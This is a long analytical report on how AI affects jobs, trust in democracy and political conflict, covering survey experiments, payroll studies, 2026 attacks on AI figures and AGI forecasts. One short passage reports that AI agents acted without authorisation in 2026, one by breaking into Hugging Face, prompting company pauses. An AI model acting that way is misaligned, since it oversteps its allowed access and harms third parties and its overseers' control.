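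Votes for a protest party are not social disruption, and people can be dissatisfied with democracy and still obey its courts. Falling turnout is a little closer to disruption, because a government has less reason to respond to people who never vote. To show that automation had broken an institution, researchers would have to study what the elected parties did in office and whether they would have won without automation. If the radical right's vote share grew from 6 to 8 per cent, it would usually remain in opposition, though it might decide who formed a coalition.

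Robots affected a fairly narrow group. American employers had about 1.7 industrial robots per thousand workers in 2015, mostly in manufacturing, and the losses fell mainly on workers without degrees, particularly men. AI systems that draft documents or write software affect office workers, many of them women or graduates. Office workers generally vote more than factory workers and know more about lobbying governments. They might resist displacement more effectively, or be slower to accept it as inevitable. The robot studies include few office workers who had lost their jobs.

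The method would also need changes before anyone could apply it to AI. Industrial robots are installed at fixed sites and counted each year, while the same AI system can be used in every office in the country, for trivial tasks in some and most of the work in others. An exposure measure based on what AI could do would miss how much each office actually uses it. Exposure to AI is also higher in cities with many office jobs, whose politics had already diverged from those of industrial towns, so differences in voting between them could easily reflect that older trend rather than an effect of AI.

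Jacobs and Kayser's finding might carry over to AI more easily because it concerns status rather than a particular machine. They studied 11 European democracies between 2002 and 2020 and compared people's occupations with those of their parents. People who had moved down were more likely to vote for the far right, while moving up did little to reduce far-right voting. If that asymmetry also applied to AI, automation that raised as many people as it lowered would still increase the far-right vote. The losers could include lawyers' children who had expected to become lawyers. But decline between generations is gradual, and the study did not cover people whose profession had shrunk within a few years.

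## Survey experiments on AI, jobs and democracy

Robots had been in factories for decades before researchers measured their effect on votes. With AI, researchers can run survey experiments before most people have lost anything to it. They randomly assign each respondent a text to read, so a difference in answers too large to be due to chance must come from the texts. They therefore don't need an instrumental variable, such as robot purchases in other countries.

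Fear of displacement can make people more politically active, in ways that range from signing petitions to arson, or it can make them withdraw from politics. Mobilised voters might get their government to restrict AI, while voters who withdraw leave the decision to companies and officials. A loss of trust could lead to either response. *Political participation in an electoral autocracy*, a study of Hungary, draws on earlier research suggesting that people who trust institutions tend to act through them, while distrust may encourage protest.

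### Trust in democracy

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) begins with survey answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards thinking that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* dates the survey to 2021 and gives the average answer as 3.16 on a five-point scale, where 3 is neutral. People who saw AI as replacing labour were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers controlled for their politics, background and attitudes to technology. This correlation doesn't show whether the belief about AI came first, since people who already think their government works badly may also expect it to let machines take people's jobs.

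The researchers therefore ran experiments with nationally representative samples of 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Each participant saw a future in which AI either eliminated more jobs than it created or created more than it eliminated. Those who saw the future with job losses reported greater erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. Granulo and colleagues' preprint had reported the same pattern in an American experiment with 400 people, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke.

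ScienceBlog describes the effect in the British experiment as "very large". Such labels normally compare the gap between two groups with the spread of individual answers, so they don't measure how many people would stop voting. Because the experiments compare the two futures with each other, part of the gap may also come from people who were reassured by the prospect of new jobs. Some participants who had just read about mass job losses may have answered questions about the erosion of trust by predicting how people would react in that future, even if their own trust hadn't changed.

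### Demand for government action

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. About 3,300 were in a control group that read nothing, and the others each read one of three short speeches by an invented politician. The control group let the researchers measure the effect of each speech separately.

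The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised that "misplaced fears" would not stop technological progress. The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and worse conditions, with the benefits going increasingly to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech called the effects uncertain and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers. All three ended with the same hope for an economy "as humane as it is advanced". Respondents had to correctly answer questions about what they had read before they could continue.

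The table shows how each speech changed the answers, in percentage points compared with the control group.

| Speech | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no clear effect |

In the control group, 64 per cent already wanted politicians to intervene, and the pessimistic speech raised that share only slightly overall. It raised demand for intervention by about 11 points in Italy and 6 in the United States, but by less than 3 in Germany, where the result could easily be due to chance.

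The speeches had less effect on which policies people wanted. All three, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution, education and constraints on big technology companies by similar amounts. The optimistic speech promised to speed up automation, so it is unlikely to have persuaded people that they needed higher unemployment benefits. More likely, reading about the subject led people to choose more policies, since they could pick as many as they liked. A tax on robots was an exception, with clearly higher support among people who read the pessimistic speech than among those who read the optimistic one.

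Workers who see AI do part of their own job may want limits on the technology more than they want redistribution. In *What If You See It?* (2025), Anelli, Colantone, Gallego and Stanig showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their occupation. According to a summary by Battiston and colleagues, the videos affected support for policies that restrict the technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not support for ordinary redistribution.

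Using AI seems to feel different from watching it do one's job. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave some of their 1,041 working-age British respondents direct experience of generative AI. The experience did not make them feel more at risk and improved their opinion of the technology, but it made them more supportive of progressive social policy. People can therefore change their minds about welfare without becoming more afraid for their own jobs.

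### Who would sign a petition, and who did

Battiston and colleagues also asked respondents whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, whose texts matched the speeches. In the control group, 45 per cent were willing to sign one. Of the whole group, 17 per cent chose the pessimistic petition, 16 per cent the balanced one and 12 per cent the optimistic one.

In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, only the optimistic and balanced speeches about AI made people less willing to sign a petition. Their abstract claims more broadly that politicising AI reduces engagement in political mobilisation. The fall was clearest in the United States, at about 5 points for each of the two speeches. In Germany and Italy it was smaller and could be due to chance. On this evidence, a politician who warned of job losses would neither discourage people from signing a petition nor persuade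 more of them to sign.

The pessimistic speech did appear to mobilise some groups, raising willingness to sign by about 7 points among people over 65 and by about 5 points among those not in work, education or training. These groups overlap. The second made up a third of the sample, which had so few unemployed people that about half the group or more must have been retired. Many of the people the speech mobilised therefore had no job to lose. The researchers tested three speeches on about a dozen groups, so chance alone would probably have produced one or two results that looked significant.

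Respondents could follow a link to the real petition at the end of the survey. About 43 per cent of the whole sample had said they would sign, but only 320 people, roughly 3 per cent, did. Those who signed were also more moderate, with 52 per cent signing the balanced petition and 36 per cent the pessimistic one.

Battiston and colleagues could not trace signatures to individual speeches, so they don't know whether any speech changed what people did. If behaviour changed in proportion to stated intentions, the 3.5-point fall in intentions after the balanced speech would mean about 0.2 points fewer signatures. The gap between intentions and signatures may be partly due to the survey's design, because the polling company did not allow the link to appear next to the question. Even so, an official who relied on stated intentions would greatly overestimate how many people would act.

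### What people believe AI will do

People bring their own views of AI to these experiments. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023. They showed respondents a short video about ChatGPT and asked what would happen if a company adopted such a tool. Eight questions covered the company's profits, demand for its products, their quality and price, and its workers' skills, wages, inequality and employment. They then used a statistical method called latent class analysis to group respondents with similar patterns of answers.

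| Group | Share | What they expect from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | Companies profit, while workers lose jobs and pay and customers get worse products at higher prices |
| Complementers | 33.5% | AI improves workers' skills and products, though hiring may fall and prices may rise |
| Uncertains | 17% | They don't know |
| Skeptics | 12% | Little changes |

Respondents could choose up to three policies from a list of ten. AI regulation and retraining were the most popular across the groups. Substituters were more likely than Complementers to favour taxing and regulating AI, but also cutting immigration, especially by low-skilled workers. Complementers were keener on education, retraining and, more surprisingly, restricting trade.

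Borwein and colleagues think populist parties diverted anger about earlier automation towards trade and migration, and that American Republicans could do the same with anger about AI. In their survey, Substituters were more likely than Complementers to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020, though his administration has since allied itself with the big AI companies. In Canada, Substituters leaned towards the left-wing New Democrats, so the fear of substitution is not consistently left-wing or right-wing.

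These beliefs probably did not cause those votes, since respondents reported votes from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. People may instead have taken their view of AI from the party or social group they already belonged to. If so, a change in the party line could change their view.

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) offers a reason that fear of displacement doesn't simply produce demands for redistribution. Jacobs surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where he also works. One in five workers said they would stay in their job even if offered a guaranteed income of 120 per cent of their salary. About a quarter worked mainly for pay and benefits, while the others valued their work chiefly for its purpose, company or status. Among people who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry, those attached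 to work for reasons other than money showed the steepest rise in political pessimism and in the belief that the system is "rigged". Income alone would not replace the purpose, company or status these people fear losing. But Jacobs did not vary respondents' expectations experimentally, so general pessimism could explain both their view of AI and their view of politics.

### Revolt, withdrawal or neither

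Granulo and colleagues' results suggest that the prospect of job losses makes people withdraw, whereas Battiston and colleagues found no clear change in either direction after the pessimistic speech. Granulo and colleagues had no group that read nothing, so a like-for-like comparison has to set bad news against good news in both studies, which makes the disagreement sharper. In Granulo and colleagues' experiments, people who saw a future with job losses were less willing to engage than those who saw one with new jobs. In Battiston and colleagues' study, pessimistic readers were, if anything, nearly 4 points more willing to sign a petition than optimistic readers.

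The difference may come from whether people were offered a remedy. Each of Battiston and colleagues' speeches ended with a politician promising to act, and the petition gave readers something specific to do. LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), a statement from the Munich university where Granulo works, describes the scenarios in his experiments only as pictures of AI replacing or creating jobs. Readers who saw a threat without a remedy may have felt that politics was pointless. This would fit Chugunova and her colleagues' finding that people think the government can do less about layoffs caused by automation than about those caused by imports. Nobody has tested the explanation directly by giving two groups the same forecast of job losses and offering a remedy to only one.

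The outcomes differ as well. A person who expects AI to create plenty of jobs has little reason to petition anyone about it, but may still be happy to join a discussion of technology policy. Both results could therefore be right. Bad news may make people less willing to take part in general but no less willing to support a particular demand.

None of this resembles the Swing riots, but a survey of people answering alone could hardly have detected the start of a revolt, which spreads between neighbours. Party leaders also matter, and Battiston and colleagues found that AI and automation took up very little of the main parties' manifestos and their leaders' Facebook posts. They think parties have held back because the issue doesn't divide voters in a way parties can use. They also cite earlier experiments in which candidates who promised to protect workers gained less support when the threat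 was automation than when it was offshoring. A large party campaigning against AI would repeat its message for months and give supporters a way to act on it, so the effects could be quite different from those of one invented speech.

New warnings seem to have little effect on what people think will actually happen. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang with 2,440 American adults. In March 2024, participants were randomly assigned to read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to a control group that read no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, those told that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates, and Menon called beliefs about automation "stubborn". Borwein and colleagues likewise found that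 telling people about AI's possible benefits for different workers hardly changed their expectations.

This makes the very large effect in Granulo and colleagues' experiment harder to interpret. A text can ask people to imagine mass job losses much more easily than it can convince them the losses are coming. If participants were reacting to an imagined future, the experiment is better evidence of how people might feel once they believed in that future than of how they would react to another alarming headline.

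To see whether the effects lasted, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the same people again about two months later. They found no remaining differences between the groups, either in demand for intervention or in support for any specific policy. If the groups were of similar size, each had about 750 people, enough to detect an effect still near 6.7 points but not one that had shrunk to 2 or 3. The American election and the fall of the German government came between the two surveys and may have made people forget the speeches.

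An effect that fades after one reading might accumulate if people met the same message every week, or shrink as they got used to it or heard the other side. The control group had already heard a good deal about AI, and 66 per cent of them expected it to reduce the number of jobs. The pessimistic speech raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic, presumably because the pessimists had little left to learn from it.

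### Loss of trust before loss of jobs

Granulo and colleagues' experiments tested the effect of reading about the future, not of losing a job. Their European data also come from a time when, according to Granulo, AI had had little effect on the labour market. If belief in displacement lowers trust, a society could suffer some of the political damage from automation years before any displacement, or without it. Kurer's finding about routine workers who still had their jobs but voted for the populist right is consistent with this.

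The official should therefore not wait for unemployment figures before looking for damage to institutions. Like the imposed disruption in the worked example, a fall in trust caused by alarming news could weaken the response to a dangerous AI system, but she should not treat it as evidence that such a system is near. The experiments are of little use for estimating the size of the effect, because trust that falls during a survey may recover within days.

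Granulo suggests telling people that the future of AI "is not predetermined, but can be shaped through democratic choices", as LMU quotes him. The experiments did not test this message, though it sounds sensible. Their two scenarios differed in what happened to jobs, not in whether voters could influence it. Simple reassurance could also backfire. A government that promised new jobs might preserve trust for a while, then lose more later if the jobs never came. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the optimistic speech made people less willing to sign a petition, so reassurance might reduce the pressure on politicians to prepare.

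## Observed effects of AI on jobs and political conflict, 2025 to 2026

The survey experiments asked people to imagine what AI would do to jobs. By late 2026, economists had more than three years of employment records from after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and police had begun investigating attacks on people connected with AI.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI already affects employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks, then compared how employment in each group had changed since ChatGPT appeared for workers of different ages.

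They found no sign of widespread displacement. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The exception was workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers (89 rather than 110 for every 100 at the start). The gap had been 15 per cent in data up to July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

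About half of the 19 per cent reflects growth in less exposed work, such as construction, so the figure is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs to AI. Workers of this age make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them were initially in exposed occupations. If their employment in those occupations had kept pace with their employment in less exposed work, total employment would be only about 1 per cent higher.

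The gap came from firms hiring fewer newcomers, not from dismissals. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. A graduate who never gets a first job has not strictly been displaced, because she had no job to lose, and she will not appear in any count of layoffs.

The strongest reason to suspect that AI is slowing employment growth among young workers is that the slowdown varies with how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether people use its chatbot, Claude, to do a task for them or to help them do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation by which an occupation leaned towards having Claude do the task. They found no such slowdown when people used Claude for help, and that use was associated with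 slight employment growth for workers over 40. A general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce this pattern.

Adjusting for other explanations shrinks the estimate by different amounts. The table shows how far employment growth for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell short of growth in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for other differences between occupations. It covers firms with records going back to 2018.

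| Adjusted for | Shortfall, in percentage points | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | ±8 |
| Remote work | 15 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 | ±10 |
| All three | 8 | ±11 |

Adjusting for education halves the shortfall and leaves it compatible with zero. Demand for educated young workers may have weakened for reasons other than AI, such as the damage the pandemic did to their schooling. But AI may also be the reason, because language models are especially good at what people learn from textbooks. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. They can't tell from the payroll data which explanation is right, because in every occupation in the least exposed fifth, at most 35 per cent of workers have degrees.

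The pandemic also complicates the comparison, because exposed occupations boomed relative to others in 2020 and some of their later decline was a return to normal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that young workers' relative employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen about 30 points from its peak, and that 13 of those points reversed the boom. Relative employment had returned to its pre-boom level by late 2022 and then kept falling.

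A larger worry is that the gap is much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the most exposed young workers fell behind by about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero. The ADP figure for the same period was 13 points. ADP's clients include few very small firms, and its sample has too many people in exposed occupations, so it may exaggerate the national gap. However, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on government records that link workers to employers, also found a large decline, as *Canaries* did. In the most exposed combinations of industry and state, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, again mainly because firms hired fewer of them.

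### Remote work as a rival explanation

Remote work spread through many of the same occupations about two years before ChatGPT. Junior staff learn partly by sitting near more experienced colleagues, and managers find it harder to supervise them at a distance, so a firm that has gone remote may prefer experienced hires. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that researchers have been blaming AI for some of remote work's effect on junior hiring. They used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

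Analyzed separately, a rise of two standard deviations in exposure to either AI or remote work is associated with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler put both into the same regression, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became indistinguishable from zero. Occupations' rankings on the two exposures have a correlation of 0.77, so the regression has to separate the effects using jobs that rank differently, such as bank tellers and receptionists, who are exposed to AI but can't work from home, and family therapists, who can work from home but are less exposed to AI.

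Lambert and Schindler also looked at what employers did, which is more convincing evidence than exposure alone. Firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors than other firms with a similar mix of occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied by repeating the regression on the payroll data as closely as they could. AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires after they accounted for remote work. They also found young workers losing ground in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. Lambert and Schindler relied on online CVs and identified juniors by role and work history, whereas the payroll study used age.

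The evidence from timing is mixed. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT, which suggests that something else started the decline. He favours remote work as the explanation. But the gap in the payroll data grew from 15 to 19 per cent between mid-2025 and mid-2026, well after most of the shift to remote work. That growth is easier to explain if AI has since added to the problem. Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025, and they say they do not rule out strong effects of AI.

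Studies of unemployment and pay also suggest that AI has played a smaller role. Fairlie and Wu (2026), cited in Rost and Stephany's *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. Employ America, a research group, points out that recent graduates had been losing ground for years before firms used much generative AI. Temple University (2026) reports that a study by its economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI.

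EPI's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years among young people both with and without degrees, and concludes that AI is unlikely to be driving the weakness. That conclusion seems premature, because young people without degrees also work in jobs exposed to AI, such as clerical work. In the payroll data, exposed occupations with few graduates shrank while unexposed ones grew. The job market could be weak for all young workers and still be somewhat weaker for those who compete with AI.

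In mid-2026 Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms how AI would change their hiring over the next two years. On average, the managers expected AI to reduce hiring of both beginners and experienced workers, but of beginners more. Rost and Stephany had predicted that demand for experienced workers would rise. They also asked managers to imagine a lasting need for extra staff, and randomly described the work as either standardised or complex. Managers' willingness to use AI instead of hiring a beginner was 0.54 points lower on a five-point scale for complex work than for standardised work. These answers are statements of intention, and the managers may hire differently in practice.

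AI has probably begun to reduce the hiring of young people in some kinds of office work. The official has no good basis for saying by how much, and she should not attribute the whole 19 per cent to AI. Like the robot studies, this research compares more exposed workers with less exposed ones, so it would miss any effect AI had on both groups.

### The labour market as a whole

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). That difference is within the payroll survey's margin of error for a single month, which is more than 100,000 jobs. Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November as unemployment rate falls* (2026) reports that employers had added an average of 86,000 jobs a month up to October 2026, before revisions took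 78,000 off the figures for September and October. They added fewer than 10,000 a month in 2025 and 166,000 a month in 2023 and 2024. Job growth was stronger in 2026 than in 2025, whereas it should have been weaker if AI were destroying jobs faster than the economy could replace them.

US unemployment fell to 4 per cent in November, partly because 178,000 people left the labour force. Such exits could hide displacement, since the official rate excludes people who have given up looking for work. But IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* also reports that the number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job fell by 547,000, to 5.5 million. Economists attribute the smaller labour force to retirement and tighter immigration. Some think the country now needs almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady, because fewer people are looking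 for work.

Finance, which employs many people in occupations exposed to AI, has lost 129,000 jobs since May 2025, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*. That total doesn't separate jobs lost to AI from jobs lost to slower lending. AI is also creating jobs. The construction of data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on, helped factories add 101,000 jobs and construction firms add 95,000 between January and October 2026. Many of those construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

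How reassuring these totals are depends on how many firms use AI, and surveys differ widely on that. Employ America reports that the Census Bureau found 3.7 per cent of American firms using AI in September 2023. Stanford University's AI Index put the share of organisations using it at 55 per cent in 2023 and 78 per cent in 2024. Most firms in the Census survey are small, while surveys like the one behind Stanford's figure draw on people in larger organisations and count an organisation if even one department uses AI. The Census figure has since risen several times over, but Esposito and Zhang note that the Bureau changed its question in November 2025, so part of the rise may come from the wording. Neither survey measures how much work AI does, so a firm that uses a chatbot to summarise meetings counts the same as one that has replaced its whole support desk.

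### Grievances without a culprit

Some researchers who study terrorism think AI often harms people through decisions that no identifiable person made, because each decision passes through so many systems, suppliers and managers. They call this an accountability gap. For instance, software refuses a woman's benefit claim under rules that engineers wrote months earlier without knowing about her. A graduate who receives forty rejections in 2026 similarly can't tell whether the cause was AI, remote work or a hundred better applicants, whereas a labourer with no winter work in 1830 could see the threshing machine and knew which farmer had bought it.

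They divide the grievances AI may create into three domains. The first is economic and includes lost work, the concentration of wealth in a few companies, and data centres' use of local electricity and water. The second concerns the state, which may fail to regulate AI or may itself use it for surveillance and war. This domain also includes the fear that AI will kill everyone, because that fear becomes a reason for violence when people decide their governments will not act. The third is personal and includes isolation, the loss of an occupation that gave someone an identity, and direct injuries, such as suicides that families attribute to chatbots. One person can hold several of these grievances at once, as when a displaced worker comes to feel that the government has abandoned her.

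The accountability gap may not make violence less likely, although research on political violence has long held that discontent turns into action more easily when there is a named person to blame. One argument is that people will instead target whoever or whatever visibly represents the system, such as a chief executive, a researcher, a data centre or the councillor who approved it. As executives hire bodyguards, attackers may choose people with less protection. On this view, the speed of AI adds to the risk because courts, benefit systems and regulators take years to adapt, and people who see no legitimate remedy are more likely to seek an illegitimate one.

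The idea is plausible but hard to test, because almost any attack fits if a clear culprit invites violence and the lack of one redirects it. It also overlooks the possibility that most people resign themselves to a harm that nobody in particular caused, as Chugunova and colleagues' findings on robots suggest. Hundreds of millions of people have some reason to resent AI, but only a handful have allegedly attacked anyone over it. The framework's proponents accept this, and claim only that grievance is necessary for this kind of violence and that something else must also push a person into it.

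### Two attacks in April 2026

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, a 20-year-old from Texas allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to the federal complaint, he then walked to the company's headquarters and told security staff that he meant to burn it down and kill the people inside. He was reportedly carrying kerosene and a list of the names and home addresses of AI executives, board members and investors.

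Four days earlier, somebody had fired 13 shots into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor, and left a note reading "No Data Centers" under the doormat. Less than a week before the shooting, Gibson had backed a proposed data centre in his district. As of spring 2026, no court had established the allegations in either case.

Neither attack looks like a response to lost work. Investigators found online writings in which the San Francisco suspect warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. In Indianapolis, residents had been protesting against the data centre because of its effects on the environment and the neighbourhood. If the San Francisco suspect's writings explain his actions, fear of superintelligence has already led to serious violence, while fear of unemployment has not, at least in these two cases, which is the opposite of what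 the history of machine-breaking would lead one to expect.

An assessor can learn very little about the frequency of attacks from two cases. Coincidences are common, so two attacks within a week of each other need not be the start of a wave. News of this kind also now attracts attention that it would not have received a month earlier. On 12 April, for example, police arrested two more people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun after a shot near Altman's house. Reports of attacks also leave out the angry people who stayed at home, so they can't show what distinguishes an attacker from everyone else with the same opinions. Establishing that job losses cause violence would take something like Caprettini and Voth's work on parishes, and there have been too few attacks and too little displacement for a comparable study of AI.

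The cases show that local officials are vulnerable, since councillors have no bodyguards and their votes are public. If councillors become afraid to hold hearings on data centres, a small institution has stopped working properly, which is closer to social disruption than anything in the employment figures. A government could also do damage by overreacting. Most people who object to AI are exercising an ordinary democratic right, and treating them as potential extremists would confirm the suspicion that legitimate objections have no effect.

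### Polls and the 2026 elections

AI is unpopular with younger Americans. In an NBC poll in March 2026, unfavourable views of AI exceeded favourable ones by 44 points among people aged 18 to 34 and by 41 points among women under 50, while men over 50 were slightly favourable. People may dislike AI in proportion to the threat it poses to their work. This fits the employment data reasonably well, since the hiring gap is largest among the young, and women on average work in more exposed occupations. But young people also use social media and chatbots more, and may object to AI for reasons unrelated to their jobs, such as fake images or electricity bills.

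Tolerance of violence is harder to judge. In December 2024, a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare. About a week later, an Emerson College poll found that 41 per cent of American voters aged 18 to 29 considered the killing somewhat or completely acceptable. The killing had nothing to do with AI, and respondents did not have to act on their answers. But the result suggests that an attack on an unpopular executive would not automatically discredit the attacker's cause among young people.

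AI companies prepared for the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 much more thoroughly than their critics could. The technology writer Brian Merchant has documented a $100 million political action committee set up to influence elections in the industry's favor, and OpenAI's part in lobbying for a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws. Battiston and colleagues had found that the parties said almost nothing about AI in 2024. By 2026 the industry's spending alone had made AI a political issue, but that spending reflects what the industry feared from legislators and doesn't measure voters' concerns.

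The election was also a poor test of how a democracy reacts to mass displacement, because none had happened. Unemployment stood at 4.1 per cent in October. Voters had more immediate complaints, including the cost of living and petrol prices, which the war in Iran had pushed up. Even in districts where a critic of AI won, it would be difficult to separate the effect of AI from that of other issues on the ballot. Researchers needed years of data from many elections to detect the small effects of robots on votes.

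### Has disruption slowed AI?

In the worked example, backlash offset the harm from disruption only if it cut the chance of superintelligence by nearly four-fifths. Nothing that happened in 2025 and 2026 reduced that chance by close to that much.

Local opposition to data centres has had the most visible effect. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents helped block or delay between March and June 2025. Yet data centre construction reached a record annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, nearly double the rate a year earlier, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Hindustan Times. Companies may have built even more without the protests, although a delayed project can move to another county. Opponents mainly raised local concerns such as noise, water and electricity, while construction workers have a reason to support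 the projects because they create jobs.

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their training and testing after AI agents had acted without authorisation, in OpenAI's case by breaking into Hugging Face. The companies were reacting to what their own systems had done, and would have had the same reason to pause in a country with full employment and no protests, so these pauses should not be counted as a benefit of social disruption. Public anxiety may have made the decision easier, but outsiders cannot tell.

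The pauses were also short. They probably delayed superintelligence by less than two months, since much other work continued and some rival companies did not stop. If the official's 30 per cent is spread evenly over the 24 years to 2050, even a two-month delay removes only about 0.2 percentage points from it. As with any delay, it matters more whether the companies used the time to make AI safer.

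Restrictions that came from fear for jobs are harder to find. The clearest example is from 2023, when Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike and won contract terms that limit how studios may use AI on scripts. Those terms protect writers but do not affect how fast anyone develops AI. Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill mentions labour markets but would require only a plan. Workers in the video experiment wanted limits on the technology, but workers can most easily win limits on its use in their own workplace, through a union or an employer.

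A stronger backlash may still come, since the people who have lost most so far are young, scattered across many employers and unsure what to blame. If many experienced workers start losing their jobs, they will have more votes, more money and a much clearer grievance. The official has no evidence yet that job losses have slowed AI enough to offset any harm the losses do, and she should not lower her estimate because she expects them to.

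## Forecasts of superintelligence and of mass job loss

By late 2026, AI had probably reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, while total employment had held up. The official's assessment runs to 2050, so she also has to rely on forecasts. Forecasters disagree almost as widely about what AI will do to jobs as about when superintelligence will arrive.

### Similar names for different events

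The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their forecasts from April and May 2026 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80 per cent chance, with a median date of 2047.

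The experts' dates, including a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, apply only if AGI arrives this century, which they thought 80 per cent likely. Their answers therefore imply an overall chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2050 and 20 per cent by 2039.

AGI in this sense could arrive without superintelligence or mass job loss. A system could qualify without greatly outperforming the best humans. It could also qualify while costing five times as much as an employee, in which case few firms would replace anyone with it.

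The wording of a survey question can change forecasts about AI by decades. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites Grace and colleagues' survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047. Researchers in the same survey who were asked about occupations instead of tasks gave a date after 2100. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the two dates should have been close.

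Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, have predicted that the first "general AI system" will arrive in the early 2030s. To count as general, a system must pass a fixed set of tests, which include assembling a model car and holding a long conversation in which judges try to identify the machine. A system could pass all of these tests and still be bad at many jobs.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo. CBS News says the group expects superintelligence within one to ten years. In 2026 the group has concentrated on a milestone that would come sooner, the automated coder, defined as AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. One of the group's forecasters puts the chance of an automated coder at 60 per cent by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January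 2035. These figures assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so they are not directly comparable with the panel's.

### Why better tests have not settled the dates

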